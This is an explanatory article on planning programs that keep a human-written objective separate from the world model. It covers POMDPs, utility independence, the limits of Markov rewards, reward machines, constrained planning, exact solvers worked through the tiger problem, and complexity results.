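# Planners that take their objective as a separate input

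## The parts of a planner with a separate objective

In artificial intelligence, planning means working out a course of action before taking it. A planning program needs a way to predict what its actions will lead to and a way to tell good results from bad ones. Designers can blend the two, as when a neural network learns from experience which action to take. A planner with a separate objective keeps them apart. A person writes a function that scores states, actions or outcomes and gives it to a search procedure, which looks for actions that score well. For example, when a driver using satellite navigation switches from the fastest route to the one without tolls, the program scores routes differently but uses the same map and traffic forecasts.

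Such a system has an objective module, a world model and a planner. The objective module is written by humans and scores actions in given situations. The world model predicts what follows from an action, and engineers write it by hand or fit it to data. The planner is the search procedure, and the other two parts interact only through it. It sends the world model a situation and a candidate action and gets back the situations that might follow, each with a probability. It sends the objective module a situation and an action and gets back a number. Then it weights the numbers by the probabilities, adds them up, and outputs the action with the best total it has found. *Agentic World Modeling*, a preprint survey by Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also separates the world model from the policy, the reward and the discount factor, which use its predictions but are not part of it. A weather emulator,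 for example, can be a good world model without a planner attached.

### States, beliefs, rewards and values

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, explain the vocabulary with an office robot that fetches mail, brings coffee and tidies a laboratory. A state describes everything about the situation at one moment that affects what happens next. In the office, it consists of the robot's location (five places), the tidiness of the lab (five grades) and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, giving 400 possible states. An action is something the robot can do in one step, such as moving to the next room or picking up the mail. Its effect may be uncertain. For example, a move might work nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it was.

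Often the program cannot read the state directly. It gets observations, which are sensor readings that depend on the state but don't identify it with certainty. The office robot's mail sensor, for example, misses waiting mail 8% of the time and reports mail in an empty box 5% of the time. The program therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. If the belief gives waiting mail a probability of 0.2 just before a reading, a positive report raises that probability to about 0.82 and a negative report lowers it to about 0.02.

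A reward is a number that scores one step. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and a utility scores a whole outcome or history. In one version of the office, the robot gets 10 on every step when no mail is waiting and it is carrying none, and loses 1 for every action except staying put. Suppose the mailbox starts empty, mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, carries it through two moves and hands it over. The robot gets 10 at the start and 10 at the end, and loses 4 for its four actions, for a total of 16.

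The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. With γ at 0.9, the second 10 in that run arrives five steps after the first and counts for only 5.9. One reason to discount is a preference for having things sooner. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain the other in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Discounting by γ gives the same expected sum as a process that stops with probability 1 − γ at every step. On that second reading, γ describes a fact about the world, such as how often a robot breaks down, and arguably belongs in the world model. Most designers still set it alongside the rewards and treat it as part of the objective.

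A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief, or for every history of actions and observations. The value of a policy π from a belief b is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that follow from using it:

V_π(b) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the next, and so on. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable. Planning offline means computing a whole policy before use, and planning online means searching afresh at each step while the system runs. The number of future steps that the search covers is the planning horizon.

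### The formal model

Put together, these pieces make a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues write it as a tuple of six items, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to s′.

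They state the discount factor separately, while Chu and colleagues count it as one of the parts, for a total of seven. If the program can always observe the state, Ω and O are unnecessary and the model is a plain Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

The formula for updating a belief shows how clean the division is. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

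b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where the denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. R does not occur in it. A robot that stands to earn a great deal from finding mail does not, on that account, assign a higher probability to there being any. Beliefs and rewards meet only afterwards, when the planner averages the reward over the belief:

ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

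Kaelbling and colleagues remark that this looks strange, since the program seems to collect reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world, so ρ is the true expected reward. If the model's transition or observation probabilities are wrong, the planner will still maximise ρ, even though it is no longer the true expected reward.

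The world model and the objective share S and A, so they are less separate than the three-box diagram suggests. R can only score what the states describe. Suppose the office manager wants no mail to sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. The original states don't record how long the mail has waited, so no reward on those states can express this wish. Boutilier and colleagues suggest adding the waiting time to the state, which means the new objective changes the world model, giving it more states and a clumsier model of the actions.

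### Where the design came from

*Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II* (Feldman and Sproull, 1977) kept a planner's objective separate from its description of the world. It used a stock puzzle of the time, in which a hungry monkey must push a box under some hanging bananas and climb on it to reach them. Alongside a symbolic description of the room, the paper gave a table of numbers that valued being fed at 200 and assigned costs to walking, pushing, climbing and eating. Box B was the best of four boxes under the original numbers, but changing the cost functions made box C better without any change to the description of the room. The paper then supposed that some boxes were cardboard and would collapse under the monkey. Using box B costs 69 before the monkey climbs, and success is worth 126 after costs, so with a 0.8 chance that the box is sound wood, the plan is worth 0.8 × 126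 − 0.2 × 69, or about 87. Planners that only looked for a sequence of actions reaching the goal could not express this trade-off between cost and reliability.

Blythe's *An Overview of Planning Under Uncertainty* (1999) places this work among the earliest of its kind. Researchers then spent years on fast algorithms for more restricted problems, and returned to uncertainty in the 1990s, once better methods of probabilistic inference and faster computers had made the computation feasible. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) brought the POMDP into AI from operations research. Its authors found the existing solution methods very inefficient. In 1999, Boutilier and colleagues showed that most AI planning models of the day were special cases of the MDP. They named two obstacles to its wider adoption. Nobody had properly explained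 the connection to planning researchers, and many of those researchers doubted that the methods would scale, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. Blythe thought tractability was perhaps the biggest open question about the new planners.

### Two meanings of "maximises expected utility"

Three hypothetical office robots all deliver the mail. The first runs a planner, which stores the reward function and the transition probabilities and searches for a good course of action whenever the robot has to act. The second was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Its trainers used the same reward function but left it in the training software and loaded only the finished policy onto the robot. The policy is a network that takes in a situation and outputs an action. The third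 follows a list of rules written by an engineer: if carrying mail, go to the office; if empty-handed and mail is waiting, go to the mailroom.

Someone watching the three robots from the corridor could not tell them apart. But when the user asks for coffee instead of mail, someone can edit a few numbers in the first robot, while the second needs more training and the third needs new rules.

All three robots might be said to maximise expected utility, but the phrase has two meanings. On the as-if reading, it means only that the robot behaves as a maximiser of some utility function would. Decision theory makes this reading easy to satisfy. Blythe explains that, given probabilities and reasonably coherent preferences over outcomes, one can always construct a utility function that gives the preferred plan the higher expected utility. Feldman and Sproull cite a related theorem that any acceptable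 strategy is equivalent to one that maximises expected utility. If the utility function may score whole histories, the preferences need not even be coherent. A function that scores 1 for every history in which the third robot follows its rules and 0 for all others makes that robot a perfect maximiser, and a suitable function can do the same for any object, even an inert one.

The robot's behaviour also does not uniquely determine its utility function. Multiplying every reward and cost by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, and raising the reward for clear mail from 10 to 12 may well leave the robot's routes exactly the same. A utility function that an observer infers from the robot's behaviour only describes that behaviour, so editing the inferred function does not change the robot.

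The procedural reading holds if the program contains a utility function and computes with it by predicting outcomes, scoring them and comparing the totals. Checking this requires inspecting the program's internals. Of the three robots, only the first does this computation while delivering the mail.

Some cases fall in between. Kaelbling and colleagues show that, for some problems, a solver can do the whole calculation in advance and reduce the result to what they call a plan graph. Each node in the graph specifies an action, and an arrow for each possible observation leads to the next node. A device running the graph acts optimally without storing a reward, a world model or a belief. The solver maximised expected utility in the procedural sense, but the device does so only in the as-if sense, so it matters which program is being described, and when. Changing the reward file after the solver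 has finished doesn't affect the device until the solver runs again.

Conversely, a planner may carry out the calculation on the function it was given and still fail to behave as a maximiser of that function, because it stopped searching too soon or because its world model was wrong. This is normal for real planners. Blythe points out that decision theory "says nothing about the task of constructing a plan with high expected utility". Searching every plan is usually infeasible, and computing the expected utility of even one can take too much computation. Anyone who hopes to steer a machine by editing its objective therefore needs the written function to drive the search and the search to come reasonably close to maximising that function.

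The planner's objective is the function in the file, which may differ from the designer's objective, meaning what the people who built the system want from it. For example, the two differ if nobody thought to penalize the robot for spilling coffee.

### The tiger problem

A puzzle from Kaelbling and colleagues has all of these parts and is small enough to work through by hand. A program faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open either door, or it can listen, which carries a small penalty and gives an unreliable hint about where the tiger is. In their version, the tiger is placed at random again after a door opens, and play continues. The version below ends when a door opens, so it needs a third state for "over". It uses a discount factor of 0.95.

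| Component | Belongs to | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| States, S | both modules | tiger left, tiger right, over |
| Actions, A | both modules | listen, open left, open right |
| Transitions, T | world model | listening leaves the tiger where it is; opening a door leads to "over" |
| Observations, Ω | world model | tiger heard on the left, tiger heard on the right |
| Observation probabilities, O | world model | after listening, the correct side with probability 0.85, the wrong side with 0.15 |
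| Starting belief | world model | 0.5 for each door |
| Reward, R | objective module | −1 for listening, +10 for the safe door, −100 for the tiger's door, 0 once over |
| Discount factor, γ | objective module | 0.95 |

Once a door is open, the observations carry no information and nothing further happens. Waiting reduces the value of the prize. Even before the penalties for listening are subtracted, a prize of 10 collected after ten rounds of listening counts for only about 6.

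The reward row has no entry for finding out where the tiger is. In a POMDP, actions that gather information are treated the same way as actions that change the world, and listening appears in this objective only as a penalty. The planner has to work out from the other numbers in the table whether listening is worthwhile, and for how long.

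## How the objective is written down

The table for the tiger problem translates into code almost row by row. *Pomdp* (Hahsler and Cassandra, 2025) describes a package for the programming language R that takes each component as a separate argument. The user enters the transitions for listening as the word "identity", because listening leaves the tiger where it is. A two-by-two matrix of 0.85s and 0.15s gives the probabilities of what the program hears. The reward is a list of five entries, each giving an action, a starting state, a resulting state, an observation and a number. A blank matches anything, so the entry for listening consists of the action, three blanks and −1. The package writes all of this to a text file in a widely used format, runs a separate solver on it and reads the policy back in. To make the tiger less dangerous, the user only has to change −100 to −20 in two entries.

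Functions can replace the lists. *Defining POMDPs and MDPs*, the guide to the Julia library POMDPs.jl, calls for a transition model, an observation model and a reward function. For the tiger problem, the reward function would take a state and an action and return −1, 10 or −100. A function can also compute rewards from quantities such as distance or fuel, which have too many possible values to list.

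The same library also accepts, in place of all three, a single function that the guide writes as s′, o, r = G(s, a). One call to this simulator returns the next state, the observation and the reward. This is convenient when the probabilities are hard to write down or the engineer already has a simulator, and it works just as well for a planner that only needs samples. But the reward is now computed inside G, perhaps a few lines below the physics, and anyone who wants to change it has to find it there first. Whether to separate the objective from the world model is therefore a coding choice, and an engineer can choose either way for the same problem and the same planner.

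Control engineers usually write costs. In model-predictive control, a program plans a short sequence of actions, executes the first part and plans again. To keep a car in its lane, the cost of one step might be

cost = w₁d² + w₂(v − v*)² + w₃a²

where d is the distance from the middle of the lane, v − v* is the gap between the actual and the desired speed, and a is the acceleration. The planner adds this up over the next few seconds and looks for the lowest total. The weights put metres and metres per second on one scale, and engineers often set them by trial and error. If the ride is jerky, they raise w₃. This can produce a car that drives well, but it is hard to say what a w₃ of 0.4 means.

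### What the numbers mean

Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, complain that the scores used by planners of their day have no precise meaning. Builders commonly gave each goal an achievement value, each action a cost and each shortfall a penalty, and scored a plan by subtracting the costs and penalties from the values. Wellman and Doyle grant that this might work reasonably well in a particular system, but nobody can check whether such scores are coherent or whether they suit another problem. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, similarly ask what a reward of 7 means, and answer that it has meaning only through the preferences that the reward function represents.

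In decision theory, utilities represent preferences between gambles. If fast delivery has utility 1 and no delivery has utility 0, giving slow delivery 0.6 means the designer is indifferent between certain slow delivery and a gamble with a 60% chance of fast delivery and a 40% chance of none. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

The theory defines utility over complete outcomes. In Wellman and Doyle's example of a large military transport operation, an outcome includes money spent, lateness, the amount and type of cargo, the strain on vehicles and crews, and safety. Nobody can write down a number for every combination, so people specify preferences about one attribute at a time and combine them. Wellman and Doyle show that doing this assumes utility independence. An attribute x is utility independent of another attribute y if preferences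 between gambles on x, with y held fixed, don't depend on the value of y. For example, suppose a commander prefers five tons of cargo for certain to an even chance of twelve tons when the convoy is on time. If cargo is utility independent of lateness, they must also prefer the certain five tons when the convoy is a day late. If their preference changes with lateness, no single function of tonnage describes what they want.

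If x is utility independent of y, the form of the whole utility function follows. Fix y at some value y₀ and call the resulting function u₁(x) = u(x, y₀). At any other value of y, u(x, y) must rank every gamble on x the same way u₁ does. Two utility functions that rank all gambles alike can differ only by a positive factor and an added constant, so u(x, y) = a·u₁(x) + b. The numbers a and b may be different for each y, so they are functions of y:

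u(x, y) = g(y)u₁(x) + h(y), with g(y) > 0

The weighted sum in the car's cost function makes the stronger assumption that g is constant. *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners* (Haddawy and Hanks, 1998) explains the extra condition, additive independence, with an example about wealth and fame. Suppose one coin flip decides whether someone is poor but famous or rich but anonymous, and another decides whether they are poor and anonymous or rich and famous. Someone with additive preferences is indifferent between the two flips, because both give even chances of wealth and of fame, and the expected value of a weighted sum doesn't depend on whether the two come together.

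With more attributes, the amount of work depends heavily on which independence conditions hold. If each attribute (except perhaps one) is utility independent of all the others, the utility function is multilinear and needs on the order of 2ⁿ constants for n attributes. If every subset of the attributes is utility independent of the rest, the function is multiplicative and needs on the order of n. For twenty attributes, that is roughly a million constants versus roughly twenty. Checking every subset would be impractical, but a theorem Gorman published in 1968 allows many independence conditions to be inferred from a few judgements. If two overlapping sets of attributes are each independent of everything outside them, so are their overlap, the parts left over and their union. Wellman and Doyle use the theorem to arrange attributes in a tree, with whichever form is valid at each branch.

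### Where a weighted sum picks the wrong plan

Haddawy and Hanks mention a goal for which independence fails, which is to have the truck fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m. Loading the truck is pointless if it has no fuel, so preferences about loading depend on the fuel. In the formula above, g would have to be zero for an empty tank, which the definition rules out. Suppose that a designer nevertheless gives half a point for each job, and the planner has three plans. One relies on a crew that has a 0.5 probability of turning up and will do both jobs if it does. Each of the other two is certain to finish one job and has a 0.2 chance of finishing the other.

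| Plan | Chance loaded | Chance fuelled | Chance of both | Weighted sum | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the crew | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fuel first | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Load first | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The planner maximises the weighted sum and rejects the plan most likely to get a usable truck. Adjusting the weights doesn't help. As long as they add up to 1, waiting for the crew scores 0.5 and the scores of the other two plans add up to 1.2, so at least one of them always scores higher. Haddawy and Hanks address this by treating "fuelled and loaded" as a single goal with two interacting parts. Wellman and Doyle allow that combining scores without checking independence may sometimes be worth the errors because it saves so much computation, but in a case like this the error is large.

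Goals can interact even when utility independence holds. Haddawy and Hanks give the example of a truck that should be clean and at the depot by noon, when the only road there is muddy. There may be no plan that achieves both goals, but the conflict comes from the road, so it belongs in the world model. The designer can still value cleanliness and punctuality separately.

### Deadlines and partial success

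Most planners in the 1990s had no utilities. Haddawy and Hanks reviewed the proceedings of three AI planning conferences between 1992 and 1996 and found 67 papers that reported an algorithm and clearly defined success. In 55 of them, a plan succeeded if the goal was true at the end, and all successful plans were equally good. This amounts to a utility function with two values, which cannot express that slightly late is better than never, that two library books are better than none, or that fuel is expensive.

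Haddawy and Hanks wanted to express trade-offs between goals without giving up explicit goals, which planners use to guide their search. They give each goal its own utility function, add one for resources such as fuel and money, and assume that all of these are utility independent of each other. In the simplest case, the total utility is a weighted sum, and the ratio of two weights specifies how much of one goal the designer would sacrifice for more of another.

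Within a goal, what to achieve is specified separately from when to achieve it. In one example, the goal is to deliver as many tomatoes as possible to a warehouse from 8 a.m. onwards. Deliveries are equally useful until noon and then lose value steadily until midnight. If the total is a weighted sum over hours, each hour from 8 a.m. to noon gets a weight of 1/10, and the later hours get 12/156, 11/156 and so on down to 1/156. A ton that arrives at noon is worth 1.3 times as much as a ton at 1 p.m. and almost 16 times as much as a ton at midnight. Partial success can also be given a numerical value. If the goal is to have block B on top of a red block, a designer might give 1 for that, 0.7 for B on a block of another colour, and 0 otherwise.

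The weighted sum over hours no longer works if the warehouse needs only 100 tons. Ten tons delivered at 7 p.m. are then valuable if nothing has arrived but worthless if the order is already complete. Haddawy and Hanks fix this by redefining the attribute as the tons delivered in each hour that do not take the total above 100. The sum then works, but scoring an hour requires knowing the running total. A planner whose states don't record that total cannot use this objective, just as the office robot could not penalize late mail until its states included the waiting time.

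### What step rewards cannot express

The value of a policy in a POMDP is also a weighted sum, with one attribute per time step and weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. The reward for each step is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the state and action at that step. This assumes a kind of independence across time.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey to a reward-maximising program through a reward function. In one version of the question, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if it gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every other policy. They proved that for some tasks in some environments, no Markov reward does this. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Going north forever and going east forever are both acceptable, but a reward that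 depends only on the current square and move cannot penalise a change of direction.

A smaller example of theirs has two states and two actions, and the program must take a different action in each state. For instance, the states could be two rooms that the program alternates between whatever it does, and the actions could be pressing a red or a blue button. The value of a policy is then a fixed multiple of its reward in room 1 plus a fixed multiple of its reward in room 2. The values of the two acceptable policies, red-blue and blue-red, have the same sum as the values of red-red and blue-blue, because both sums contain the same four terms. So no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies better than both of the others.

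Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks at a time for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the tasks were inexpressible as reward functions. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They also show that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function works in all of them. A designer who keeps a separate objective module but replaces the world model may therefore find that the old rewards no longer express the old task.

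Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define a goal differently, as a preference between histories, or between gambles on histories. They object that if a goal is simply a list of good policies, achieving it takes no more intelligence than carrying out a policy on the list. For planners their definition is the more natural one, since a designer who already knew the good policies would hardly need a planner. They then prove that a Markov reward can represent a preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms:

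- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1.

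The first four are the standard axioms for expected utility, and they already guarantee a utility function over whole histories. The fifth allows a program to compute that utility one step at a time:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the history that starts with step t and continues with h. The discount may vary from step to step, so this covers more than the single γ of the tiger problem. Under the fifth axiom, an earlier step may shrink the difference between two continuations but may not reverse it. The button task violates this axiom because blue is the better continuation after red in room 1 but the worse one after blue.

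Completeness is also a substantive demand. Some people hold that certain values, such as justice and mercy, cannot be compared, which is different from being equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a designer who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals that don't involve such incomparable values.

### Adding memory

When a reward needs to depend on the past, the usual fix is to give the objective a small memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) does this with a finite state machine that tracks events in the world and changes the reward function as it goes. In the paper's example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in state u₀, where nothing earns a reward. When the robot picks up coffee, the machine moves to state u₁, where reaching the office earns 1 and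 ends the task. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward.

The robot's position and the machine's state together determine the reward for entering the office, so the planner can treat each such pair as one state of an ordinary MDP and use the usual methods. This makes the problem larger, since a machine with two working states would double the office robot's 400 states. The objective "always move in the same direction" needs only five machine states, one for the start and one for each of the four possible directions. A reward machine can count up to a fixed limit by having one state per number, but it cannot keep an unlimited count. It also relies on a labelling function to detect events such as picking up coffee, and if that function is wrong, the machine gives rewards for the wrong things.

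### Rewarding knowledge

Sometimes a designer wants the program to find something out for its own sake, as when a drone's only task is to locate a ship. Ordinary rewards on physical states can't express this directly, because the planner averages them over its belief. Suppose that in the tiger problem, certainty that the tiger is on the left scores 1, and so does certainty that it is on the right. A fifty-fifty belief then also scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, so listening can't raise the score.

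A belief-dependent reward replaces the average with another function of the belief. A common choice is to penalize entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit at even odds, about 0.61 bits after the program has heard the tiger once, and 0 when it is certain. The two modules are then no longer fully separate, because the objective scores the output of the world model. If an engineer overstates the accuracy of the program's hearing, say as 0.99 instead of 0.85, the program gets a high reward for being confident, whether or not it is right.

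Adding an action can achieve much the same with an ordinary reward. For example, the program could announce where the tiger is and receive a reward of 1 if it is correct. The expected reward is 0.5 before listening and 0.85 after one report, so information has value, and the reward still depends on the tiger's actual location. A faulty world model can mislead the planner here too, but the rewards the planner receives will reveal the fault.

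### Limits in place of weights

If the objective penalizes harm with a weight, a large enough reward will always outweigh the penalty. For example, a robot that loses 5 points for each unit of damage will accept two units to make a delivery worth 11 points. Designers who don't want this can set a limit instead. A constrained POMDP has one or more cost functions separate from the reward, each with a limit, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected costs stay within the limits. The designer can state a limit in units of damage, without deciding how much damage a delivery is worth.

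*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a reward with several numbers per step can characterise any given set of deterministic policies, including sets that no single-number reward can. But Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressive power comes from violating at least one of their axioms, and they show how constraints conflict with independence and continuity.

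A limit on average damage can conflict with independence. Suppose a robot may cause at most 1 unit of damage on average. Its fast route earns 10 and causes 2 units of damage, and its careful route earns 5 and causes none, so it must take the careful route. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot goes out at all. The fast route then causes 1 unit on average, which is allowed, and earns 5 on average against 2.5 for the careful route, so the robot should plan to take the fast route. The coin flip reverses the choice even though it has nothing to do with either route. Penalizing damage by a fixed weight can't reproduce this reversal, because the coin flip halves both routes' scores and leaves their order unchanged.

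Many designers would find this reversal odd, especially after the coin has landed and the robot has set off. It happens because the limit applies to an average over all possible outcomes. For the same reason, a policy that causes no damage in 99 runs and 100 units of damage in the hundredth satisfies the limit of 1. Ruling it out requires a risk measure or a limit on every run. Model-predictive controllers often use these stricter limits, such as requiring a car to stay in its lane at every predicted step. If an obstacle blocks the lane, there may be no plan that satisfies every limit, and the planner then returns nothing. Engineers therefore often replace the strict limit with a very steep penalty for leaving the lane, which still requires them to choose a weight.

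## How an exact solver turns the objective into actions

Given a world model and an objective, a solver searches for the policy with the highest value. An exact solver returns a policy that scores at least as high as any other for the same number of steps. It works backwards from the last step, repeating a single operation.

With one step to go, it averages each action's reward over the belief and picks the highest result. With more steps to go, an action also affects what the program will know later. The solver therefore runs through the observations that might follow the action. For each one, it computes the probability of that observation and, with the Bayesian update formula, the belief that would result. It then looks up what that belief is worth with one step fewer to go. The value of belief b with t steps to go is

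V_t(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) V_{t−1}(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief after action a and observation o. This operation is a Bellman backup, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. The bracket contains the expected utility of taking action a and then continuing as well as possible, and "max" selects the action with the highest one. A program that runs this line maximises expected utility in the procedural sense. The reward function appears only in the first sum. An action that merely gathers information, such as listening for the tiger, can make up for its cost only through the second sum, by leading to beliefs with higher values.

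### Storing the values as vectors

There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the solver can't run a separate backup for each. Smallwood and Sondik published a solution in 1973, which Kaelbling and colleagues explain with policy trees. A policy tree has an action at the top and a branch for each observation, leading to a smaller tree. One two-step tree for the tiger problem is "listen; after a sound on the left, open the right door; after a sound on the right, listen again". This tree is worth 6.93 if the tiger is on the left and −16.06 if it is on the right. The solver stores these two numbers as a vector. The tree's value at any belief is their average, weighted by the probabilities of the two states. If the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, the tree is worth 0.85 × 6.93 − 0.15 × 16.06, or about 3.48.

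If we plot value against the probability that the tiger is on the left, each tree gives a straight line. The optimal value at each belief is the height of the highest line there, so the value function is made of straight segments and rises towards both ends. With one step to go, the lines are (10, −100) for opening the right door, (−100, 10) for opening the left door and (−1, −1) for listening, where each pair gives the value if the tiger is on the left and the value if it is on the right. Opening the right door is best only if the probability that the tiger is on the left is above 0.9. Kaelbling and colleagues connect the function's shape with the value of information, since a program that is nearly certain of the state can choose its actions better than one that is unsure.

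With three actions and two observations, the number of trees grows from 27 at two steps to 2,187 at three and more than 14 million at four. Most of them are not the best at any belief. For example, "listen once and trust the sound" is worth −7.175 wherever the tiger is, while listening twice is worth −1.95, so the solver can delete the first tree. It can then build longer trees from only the remaining ones, because at every belief some remaining tree is at least as good as any deleted tree. The witness algorithm, which Kaelbling and colleagues present, avoids generating most of the useless trees. It looks for a belief at which the best value from its current set of trees is below the true value, adds the best tree for that belief, and stops when no such belief remains.

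For a task without a fixed end, the solver repeats the backup until the values hardly change. If the last backup changed no value by more than ε, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most 2εγ/(1 − γ), which is 38ε when γ is 0.95. Some problems need infinitely many vectors for an exact solution, but the solver can get as close to it as the user likes.

### The tiger problem solved by hand

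In the version of the tiger problem that ends when a door opens, sounds from opposite sides cancel out, so the belief depends only on k, how many more sounds have come from one side than the other. Each increase of 1 in k multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the side with more sounds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. Opening the opposite door at k = 1 has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The same calculation gives 6.68 at k = 2 and 9.40 at k = 3.

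Listening is never worth more than −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, because the best that can follow is the prize one step later. The program should therefore open a door at a lead of three or more. Suppose that it listens at shorter leads, and let V₀, V₁ and V₂ be the values at leads of zero, one and two. At a lead of one, the next sound comes from the leading side with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. At a lead of two, this probability is 0.829. The backups are then

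V₀ = −1 + 0.95 V₁

V₁ = −1 + 0.95 (0.745 V₂ + 0.255 V₀)

V₂ = −1 + 0.95 (0.829 × 9.40 + 0.171 V₁)

| Lead, k | Chance that the tiger is on the leading side | Value of opening now | Value of listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 3.77 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 5.02 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.68 | 7.22 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.40 | 8.01 |

Listening is better in the first three rows and opening is better in the last, so the assumption was right and the policy is optimal. Its value at the start is about 3.77. It listens 4.2 times per episode on average and opens the tiger's door about once in 183 episodes. Opening at a lead of two would save one or two rounds of listening, but the program would open the tiger's door in 3% of episodes, and the policy's value would fall to 3.30.

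In the version by Kaelbling and colleagues, the game restarts after a door opens, so listening again delays every later prize as well as the current one. The best policy therefore opens at a lead of two. With γ at 0.95, a new game is worth about 19.37, so opening at a lead of two is worth 6.68 + 0.95 × 19.37, or about 25.1, while listening again is worth about 24.4.

### What is left of the objective in the policy

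The finished policy is to listen until the program has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other, then open the other door. The policy doesn't mention the rewards, but the threshold of three depends on the prize, both penalties, the discount factor and how accurately the program hears. With everything else fixed, any penalty for the tiger's door between about 79 and about 452 gives the same policy, so nobody could work out from the policy that the penalty was 100.

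The required lead can also change while the objective stays the same. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening from 0.85 to 0.65 in their repeating game, the required lead rose from two to five. Someone who saw only the policy could not tell whether the designer had increased the penalty for opening the tiger's door or made listening less accurate.

Storing the policy as vectors preserves more numbers, but these are totals. In the one-episode game, the vector for the starting belief is (3.77, 3.77). After discounting, about 8.04 of each total comes from the prize, −0.44 from the tiger and −3.83 from listening. The backup keeps only the sum of these amounts. The policy can run without the objective used to compute it, but an engineer who wants the breakdown has to evaluate the policy again for each kind of reward.

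### How hard exact planning is

Kaelbling and colleagues found that even the witness algorithm became impractical beyond about fifteen states and fifteen observations. Much of this difficulty comes from the problem itself. If the program can always observe the state, long-established methods find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that with partial observation and a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists generally expect them to need more than polynomial time in the worst case.

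Solving the problem in advance doesn't avoid this difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, most likely, no device with polynomial memory and polynomial time for each decision can carry out an optimal policy for every such problem, even after unlimited preparation. Settling for the best policy with a short description still leaves a hard calculation. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that even calculating the expected reward of a given small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE.

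Without a fixed horizon, the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case correctly, however long it runs. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves this for the question of whether any policy has a value above a given threshold. The proof adapts an older result about machines that read a string of symbols and move randomly between states, which showed that no algorithm can always tell whether some string makes such a machine accept with more than a given probability. Finding such a string is equivalent to finding a plan if each symbol is an action and the planner observes nothing.

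The result also holds with discounting, but a solver can then approximate the best value as closely as the user likes. Increasingly close estimates eventually show whether the value is above or below the threshold, unless the two are equal. Without discounting, even approximating the best value is undecidable.

These are worst cases, and some classes of problem are easier. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) studies ρ-decodable POMDPs, in which some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. For example, guessing the tiger's side from the last sound is right with probability 0.85, whichever side the tiger is on.

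Given the time of its last correct guess, the program could compute its belief from only the actions and observations since then. That time is unknown, but the program can keep a probability distribution over the possible times. Even if each guess has only a 10% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one of 66 guesses is correct is 99.9%. The algorithm of Dobson and colleagues therefore needs only a short stretch of history and a rounded version of this distribution.

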